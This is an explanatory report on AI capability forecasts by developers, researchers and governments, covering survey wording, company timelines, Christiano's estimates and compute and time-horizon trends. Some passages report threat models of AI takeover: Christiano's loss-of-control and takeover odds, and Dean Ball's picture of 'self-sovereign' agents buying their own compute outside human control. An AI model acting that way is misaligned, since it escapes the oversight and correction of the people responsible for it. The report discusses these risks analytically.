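# How AI developers and governments forecast the effects of advanced AI, and how the forecasts bear on military use and regulation

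## What do forecasts of transformative AI predict, and who makes them?

An AI forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or about how those abilities will affect the economy, jobs or the balance of military power. The companies that train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) make such claims in essays, interviews and policy papers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and China's DeepSeek. Governments make forecasts in strategies, intelligence assessments and budget projections. Academics, professional forecasters and prediction platforms supply numbers that both developers and governments quote. The predicted dates range from this year to well into the next century. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but a fair amount comes from people using one word for different events or reading a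 plan as a prediction.

### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, use a less demanding definition, which requires only performance at or above human level and does not require autonomy. Neither definition specifies which tasks count or how many of them make up "most". Several well-known forecasters use a stricter definition, which requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

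Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters who want a measurable definition often define it as AI that accelerates economic growth tenfold. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, instead sets the threshold at AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad.

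Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it more strictly, as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. By that definition, an AI that outperforms every individual scientist would not qualify if a large laboratory could still outperform it.

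Ord thinks these terms are usable despite their vagueness. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see from below and plan for, though none of them can name the step at which they enter it. Researchers may already be at the stage where the boundary is unclear. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is far too small for us to learn much about the profession, but the respondents disagreed about whether AGI already exists even though they were all given the same definition.

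### How the wording of a question moves the date

The research group AI Impacts has repeated a large survey of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 respondents who had all published at leading AI venues. The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

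People usually call these dates medians, which is nearly right. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. If $F_i(t)$ is respondent $i$'s probability that the milestone is feasible by year $t$, the headline date is the year at which the average curve reaches one half:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t) = 0.5$$

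The 69-year gap is strange. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The time society needs to adopt the technology should not account for the gap, because both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues nonetheless write that the later figure requires economic deployment as well as capability. The business news site PYMNTS, in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, likewise calls the gap a lag between feasibility and societal transformation.

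Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not tasks, or may have factored adoption into their answers despite the instruction not to. If they did factor it in, the adoption reading describes what some respondents had in mind, but nobody can tell how many.

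Forecasts for the same milestone also depend heavily on the format of the question. The survey gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For the tasks milestone, the forecast date for even odds was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the data, shows the same effect in the raw answers. The median respondent asked for the year of even odds chose 20 years out, while the median respondent asked for the chance of success within 20 years said 30%.

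Adamczewski also pooled the tasks and occupations answers and got a combined date of 2073. Part of that shift comes from using the median of the curves instead of the mean, a choice he says he is unsure about. He found that the tasks result has had far more coverage than the occupations result, so most people have heard the earlier of the two dates.

AI Impacts has since published a newer round of its survey, run in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the forecast dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. Both dates are earlier than before, and the gap between them has narrowed to 56 years. The sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

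A shared term can hide a change of definition as well. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, also asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", and the median answer was even odds by about 2040 to 2050. Next to 2047, that looks like a decade in which expert opinion stood still. But Müller and Bostrom meant machines that could carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person, a much easier target than beating people at every task. The later respondents expected something harder at about the same date. (Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, at one point attach the older wording to the newer survey.)

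Prediction platforms need an event that a referee can verify, so they write narrower criteria than surveys do, and these are easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. On Metaculus, the best-known platform, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Percentages can mislead in the same way as dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of scientists, economists, industry figures and skilled forecasters. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress. The institute later restored the question's original wording, according to a discussion note under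 its *Introducing LEAP*.

A single date also leaves out most of what a careful forecaster believes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Forethought presents it, his most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects slower progress, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

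| Event forecast | Forecaster | Year of even odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Forethought |
| AI doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Ord | 2038 | Forethought |
| AI fully automates remote work | Erdil | 2045 | Forethought |
| AI does most professions as well as a typical person | Experts in an older survey | 2040–2050 | Müller and Bostrom |
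| AI does every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI could do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasts can also cause confusion because they refer to different stages in a technology's life. Sarma and colleagues separate three. Capability exists once some AI system can do a given task, most likely inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when that capability is part of widely used products or work routines. Societal transformation begins when the effects show up at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

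AI researchers mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists mostly forecast how it will change the economy. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

These forecasts differ in how long they expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its capabilities. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. If two government departments both expect AGI-level capability in 2030, one that assumes a similar lag will look for large economic effects between 2050 and 2070, while one that assumes a three-year lag will look for them in 2033. The argument for a short lag is that software spreads through data centres that already exist (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch) and that sufficiently capable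 AI might help with its own roll-out. The argument for a long lag is that sign-ups are the most superficial form of deployment. Factory owners in 1900 could also buy electric motors quickly, but the productivity gains came much later.

Different policies should respond to different stages of AI development. Security measures have to be based on what a model can do, because a model that can help attack a power grid is dangerous even while only one company has it. Labour and education policy can usually wait for evidence of AI's economic effects.

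### Forecasts, targets, planning assumptions and labels

A forecast in the strict sense names an event, a date and a probability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one in May 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that he gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028. People may disagree about what counts as "autonomously", but the forecast can at least be compared with the AI systems that exist at that date.

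A company target states what a firm is trying to do. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits the company to attempt to build AGI but makes no forecast, and states that the timeline "remains uncertain". Targets are some evidence of what a firm thinks is possible, since firms rarely spend billions on things they consider impossible, but a firm may choose an ambitious date to motivate staff or attract investors.

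Many corporate statements make predictions that are hard to test. OpenAI writes in *Built for broad benefit* that it believes AI doing AI research will become the determining factor in the pace of progress "within the next few years". This prediction is important if true, but OpenAI gives no probability for it, and there is no agreed way to tell whether it has failed.

A planning assumption is a future that an organization prepares for without claiming that it is the most likely one. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because being unprepared would do so much harm. Sarma and colleagues want US agencies to treat early AGI the same way. If an agency did, its contingency plan for AGI in 2028 would not be evidence that anyone there expected AGI that year. The public often misses this distinction. By the time Kokotajlo and his co-authors were writing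 *AI 2027*, he regarded 2027 as an illustrative early case, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all AI, so the phrase in a federal document is not necessarily a forecast that machines will surpass the best human minds.

### Who speaks for developers and for governments

Chief executives' forecasts get the most attention. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Chief executives have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also have products to sell and regulators to persuade, and it is hard to know how far to discount their forecasts for that reason. The heads of the leading laboratories expect much more progress than the median member of the Longitudinal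 Expert AI Panel, according to Portfolio.

Company documents give the position of the firm as a whole, and they go out of date. OpenAI built its 2018 charter around AGI. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), an article on the German technology site heise, reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give more space to current questions of power and politics. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also says it must be ready to update its positions as it learns more. A quotation from the charter is therefore weak evidence of what the company expects now.

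Staff at AI companies also make personal forecasts, which are not company positions. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites his figure alongside a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Williams's assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Research papers by staff do not necessarily state company positions either. Genewein and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, say that AGI may come within a decade, but also that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology" on the scale of the internet.

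Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Disagreement inside one company is therefore not a sign that somebody is hiding something.

Governments contain even more groups that speak about advanced AI. Presidents and prime ministers set ambitions and choose labels, often with voters or a rival state in mind. Defence ministries mostly use planning assumptions, while intelligence services try to estimate what other countries will be able to do. Testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine existing models, so their evidence bears on capability. Finance ministries, central banks and budget offices forecast output and employment, so their work bears on how far AI transforms the economy. Legislatures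 hear from all of these groups, and from the companies, before they write law.

These bodies can contradict one another without any of them being wrong about the technology. A testing institute might report a jump in what models can do while a budget office leaves its growth forecast unchanged. They also worry about different mistakes, because a defence planner is blamed for ignoring an unlikely disaster and a budget forecaster for counting on growth that never came. Differing definitions add to the disagreement. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

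## What do the leading AI developers expect, and by when?

The dates that heads of American AI companies now give are often for AI that can do AI research. They still mention AGI, but a system that could help build its own successors might bring every later milestone forward. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. Some people use the term for models that help human researchers, and others for a loop that runs without people, so two executives can agree that it has begun and still expect very different things next year.

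### OpenAI

OpenAI's firmest date comes from a roadmap of targets that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented in autumn 2025. The roadmap set September 2026 as the deadline for an AI "research intern" and March 2028 for a full AI researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have reached the first milestone by its own measurements. It defines an "intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

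The 2028 system would work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" but gives no probability of meeting the date. It also says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that a rapid version is not necessarily something to pursue. March 2028 is therefore OpenAI's goal for a supervised system, not its forecast of an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability once AI does most AI research).

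In August 2026 Sam Altman told *TIME* that before the end of the year OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). Altman considers the ability to "invent new things" especially close to what he means by AGI, whereas OpenAI's charter defines the term by economically valuable work in general. A model could prove new theorems and still be unreliable at ordinary office work. The forecast is hard for anyone else to score because it depends on whether Altman would call the system AGI.

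In the same article, Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, estimated that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae points out that there is no scale for measuring this. Even if there were, the figure would not give a date, because the last 20% could take longer than the first 80%.

Pachocki is more careful and more worried. In "An Alien Mind", an essay OpenAI published in September 2026, he reports a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thinks that if development stays on its present path, the next few years will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, from systems that increasingly drive their own development.

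He followed this with a second essay on 22 November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports a warning that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives a narrower version, in which AI may in 2027 help discover improvements to pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). The narrower claim is much easier to satisfy. Pachocki also credits most of OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

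The November essay contains an unusual kind of forecast, tied to a measurement instead of a year. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, a token being a short piece of text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens its average loss $L$ and its perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

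On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki expects that new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 would be equivalent to a choice between about two. Pachocki says he does not know what the new capabilities would be, so his forecast does not help a government decide what to prepare for.

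Altman's latest statements suggest that he expects AI progress to keep accelerating, with some conditions. On 30 November he wrote that society would "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to become, and that the difficulty of monitoring and aligning models would limit progress in the immediate term. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints the post in full. The next day, at Amazon's cloud conference, he predicted another acceleration in 2027 and called OpenAI's next class of models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The audience was full of potential customers, so his conference remarks probably deserve more skepticism than the post.

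OpenAI's leaders expect enormous effects. In OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles, Altman wrote that what people can do with AI will "dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity. At the Amazon event he talked about new science and about individuals building things that once took a full team years. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), he has also named two ways AI could go very badly: humans could lose control of the future to it, or power could concentrate in one person or company. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a more specific loss of control in a personal essay that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) covers. He imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power outside human control.

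### Anthropic

Anthropic mostly avoids the term AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes instead about "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a remote worker could do at a computer. In a February 2025 statement, reproduced by Forethought, he said such capabilities would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". He compared them to a new country of geniuses appearing in a data centre. A month later, Anthropic told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Because this was the company's official position, in a document meant to shape federal policy, it is better evidence of what Anthropic believed than an interview would be.

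Amodei has since become somewhat less definite about the date. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further off. The early end of that range is 2027 or the start of 2028. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

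Jack Clark's May 2026 forecast is the easiest of Anthropic's to use because it includes probabilities. He gave about a 30% chance that an AI able to build its own successor unaided will exist by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If 2027 passes without such a system, these figures imply about a 43% chance that it will arrive in 2028 (the remaining 30 points out of 70). Such a system would be much harder to achieve than OpenAI's supervised researcher, so the two companies' forecasts differ more than their 2028 dates suggest.

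Amodei has argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that sustained economic growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible. He also gives military power more attention than most chief executives do. He thinks a country with sole access to powerful AI could dominate all others, and he worries about autocracies using AI for surveillance and swarms of autonomous weapons. Anthropic's expectation of a short timeline is therefore tied to a view about which countries should develop powerful AI first.

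### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity to produce new scientific theories. His co-founder Shane Legg sees a 50% chance by 2028 of what he calls "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that a typical person can. Their different definitions probably explain much of the gap. In a 2025 paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind's researchers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They said they were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that such a system would exist by 2030. This is closer to a planning assumption than a forecast, and they used it to argue for preparing early.

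Google's leaders have begun to talk about recursive self-improvement (RSI) too. On 14 October 2026 the co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as quoted in *2027* by the blogger therandomarchivist. Brin was describing people and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that he expected RSI to speed up Google's training and releases further over the next twelve months. In these remarks, neither man gave a date for AGI or claimed that the process could run without researchers.

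Elon Musk gives the earliest dates. In January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any single person by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. He said it would be smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. He had earlier expected AI to be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. xAI's dates come almost entirely from Musk's interviews and posts, with little written explanation of how he arrived at them.

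Meta has not given a date for superintelligence, but Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that it was "in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably determine the path the technology takes. He promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help each person pursue their own aims. His forecast is mainly about who will benefit, and he contrasted it with a future in which AI replaces large parts of society's work.

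Mustafa Suleyman leads a team at Microsoft that will pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced capabilities built to serve people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. In February 2026 he predicted that AI would fully automate most tasks that office workers do at a computer within 12 to 18 months. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI and proposed testing instead whether the world economy is growing at 10% a year. By that test, AGI could be a long way off even if Suleyman is right about office tasks.

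### Developers outside the United States

Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, is the clearest dissenter among the heads of frontier developers. In 2024 he compared talk of AGI to talk of creating a god and said he did not believe in AGI. His view also fits Mistral's commercial interests, because the company sells models that other companies can adapt and run themselves, and a future in which a few systems overtake everyone would not suit that business.

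The Chinese companies differ from one another about as much as the American ones do. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. He said this before DeepSeek released the models that made it famous, so it may not reflect his view today. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the larger goal was superintelligence. He described stages leading to it, from AI that learns from people to AI that improves itself, but gave no date for the last stage. Zhang Peng of Zhipu said in 2025 that by 2030 AI might surpass people in some respects but remain well behind them in many others. These remarks do not support the common assumption that Chinese developers are working towards a single known date.

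| Developer | Speaker and date | Event | Stated timing | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company, September 2026 | AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 | Target |
| OpenAI | Altman, August 2026 | A system he would call AGI | Before the end of 2026 | Forecast, no probability |
| OpenAI | Pachocki, November 2026 | AI helps find better pre-training methods | As soon as 2027 | Possibility |
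| Anthropic | Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | One to two years at the earliest | Possibility |
| Anthropic | Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its own successor without people | 30% by end of 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | Forecast |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade | Forecast |
| Google DeepMind | Legg, 2025 | AI that matches a typical person's cognition | 50% by 2028 | Forecast |
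| xAI | Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any single person | 2026 or 2027 | Forecast, no probability |
| Microsoft | Suleyman, February 2026 | AI automates most office tasks done at a computer | 12 to 18 months | Forecast, no probability |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Personal superintelligence | No date | Aim |
| DeepSeek | Liang, July 2024 | AGI | Two, five or ten years | Open range |
| Zhipu | Zhang, 2025 | AI surpasses people in some respects | Possibly by 2030 | Possibility |
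| Alibaba | Wu, September 2025 | Superintelligence | No date | Aim |
| Mistral | Mensch, 2024 | Rejects the idea of AGI | No date | Scepticism |

Two developers with similar dates may also expect different amounts of change. Hassabis has said that AI's effect could be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and come ten times as fast. Genewein and colleagues at his company allow that the effect could be only as large as the internet's. A minister who hears "AGI by 2030" from both would be right to ask how much change each expects, because only the larger effect would overwhelm existing institutions within a few years.

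### Paul Christiano's one in three

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, speaking only for himself, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, the most alarming recent forecast from anyone close to a developer. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made ChatGPT practical. He led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre from 2024 to 2026, still advises it, and runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026).

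In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. He was describing AI that would be much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of controlling. The quotation comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026).

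BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) covers the second of three public lectures he gave that month, in which he argued that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than people had seen in the previous decade. He then asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar month. He considers the two fields alike in many ways, though machine learning is messier and its experiments need more computing power. It also gets far more money and attention, since automating it is a major goal of AI companies. A similar jump in machine learning would produce better AI researchers, and the world might get ten years of AI progress in one.

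The weak point in this argument is the step from mathematics to machine learning. A proof needs little except thought and checking, whereas a new training method needs experiments that take time and hardware. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its own researchers' effort. If AI did 80% of research work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, research would go only five times faster. To get ten years of progress in one, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, including some of the judgement about which ideas to pursue. Christiano presumably thinks this could happen soon, though he puts the chance of it happening within the year at one in three.

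News reports have tended to conflate several of Christiano's estimates. He put the risk of losing control of AI over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. If nearly all of that danger comes from superintelligence, the full-speed figures imply that he thinks people would lose control in at least 30% of cases where superintelligence arrives. In the first lecture, he also called an AI takeover "something like a coin flip", but only if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower because he does not expect them to behave that way. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody, including the American president, could stop them.

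Christiano says that these figures are subjective and that no quantitative model produced them. His estimates have also changed a lot. In an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel gave Christiano's estimates as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Those were for AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects the energy of a whole star, so they are not directly comparable with the new figures. Still, Christiano now says that his most obvious mistake has been to expect slower progress than occurred. This could be a reason to trust the new estimate, because he is following the evidence, or a reason to expect it to change again.

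Other forecasters made similar revisions in the same weeks. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, then moved its forecasts earlier. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, changed his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group's members now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which replaces Kokotajlo's published median of 2030 for a similar milestone. All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz, who shares most of their worries, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He suggests in *Quickly, There's No Time*, written as thezvi, that some people are overreacting to a report that confirmed what Anthropic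 and OpenAI had been saying for months.

### Yann LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company, thinks nearly all of these forecasts rest on the wrong technology. He expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, but he does not believe that large language models will do so. They learn mainly from text, which he thinks contains too little of what people know about the physical world.

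LeCun has supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly $10^{15}$ bytes of visual data. The largest language models of early 2024 had trained on about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text, about a fiftieth as much. He thinks a system needs to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan.

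The calculation is less decisive than it looks, because bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eye takes in repeats what it saw a moment earlier, while text is a dense summary of what people found worth writing down. LeCun also has a commercial interest, since his company is building the alternative. His objection is strongest against forecasts about robots and physical work. But Christiano's scenario begins with AI research, which people do almost entirely with text and code, and a model that did it well enough might find the architecture LeCun thinks is missing.

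## What evidence do developers give for their forecasts?

Developers mostly forecast by extending trends. Partly public data on the growth of computing power and the rise in test scores support the claim that AI will keep improving at about its recent pace. Forecasts of much faster progress, such as Clark's and Christiano's, also depend on how much AI will speed up AI research. Nearly all the evidence about that speedup comes from inside the companies, and outsiders had seen little of it until November 2026.

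### Training compute and better algorithms

Training compute, the total computation used to train a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Researchers also keep finding more efficient algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, collects estimates of both trends. A common estimate for algorithms is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the product of the two, called "effective compute", grows about 13.5-fold a year.

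Developers pay attention to this number because capability has followed compute fairly closely across many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute does, the trend implies

$$\Delta\text{ECI} \approx 6.5 \times \ln(4.5 \times 3) \approx 17 \text{ points a year.}$$

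For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The trend therefore predicts another gap of that size roughly every year. Forecasting a date for AGI also requires an assumption about which score a model would need to replace a scientist.

The inputs to the arithmetic are also uncertain. Developers have published little about training compute since 2024, and estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and a chart of those runs leaves out the experiments that used the rest. Training compute has grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year. It cannot do so indefinitely, because a single run cannot keep taking a larger share of the chips. Local opposition may also slow data-centre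 construction. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects because of it in the first three months of 2026.

### Benchmarks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, relies on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. On SWE-bench, a model receives real software and a bug report and has to fix the bug. Scores went from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

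Once models reach the top score on a test, it cannot measure further progress. Test designers build harder tests, but Stanford HAI (2026) found that tests expected to last for years now last only months. Scores on the old and new tests are not comparable, so forecasters cannot combine them into a long-term trend. A high score can also overstate how useful a model is. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most work.

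### METR's time horizons

METR tried to get round this problem by measuring every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. The original study combined three sets of tasks, from snippets of software work that take a person a few seconds to research problems that give an expert a full day's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the human time $t$:

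$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes.

The horizons have grown very fast. Understanding AI lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A natural milestone is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Getting there from 12 hours takes

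$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{12}\right) \approx 3.8 \text{ doublings.}$$

The date depends on how long each doubling takes. METR's long-run trend since 2019 was a doubling every seven months. In January, METR (2026) published an update with doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. Anthropic uses roughly four months. The dates in the table are projected from the release of Opus 4.6, and the last column is for 80% success instead of 50%.

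| Doubling time | Trend | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Anthropic | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | METR, models since 2019 | April 2028 | April 2030 |

METR made the same kind of projection in March 2025 and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Even the slowest trend now reaches the 50% milestone before late 2028, the start of that range.

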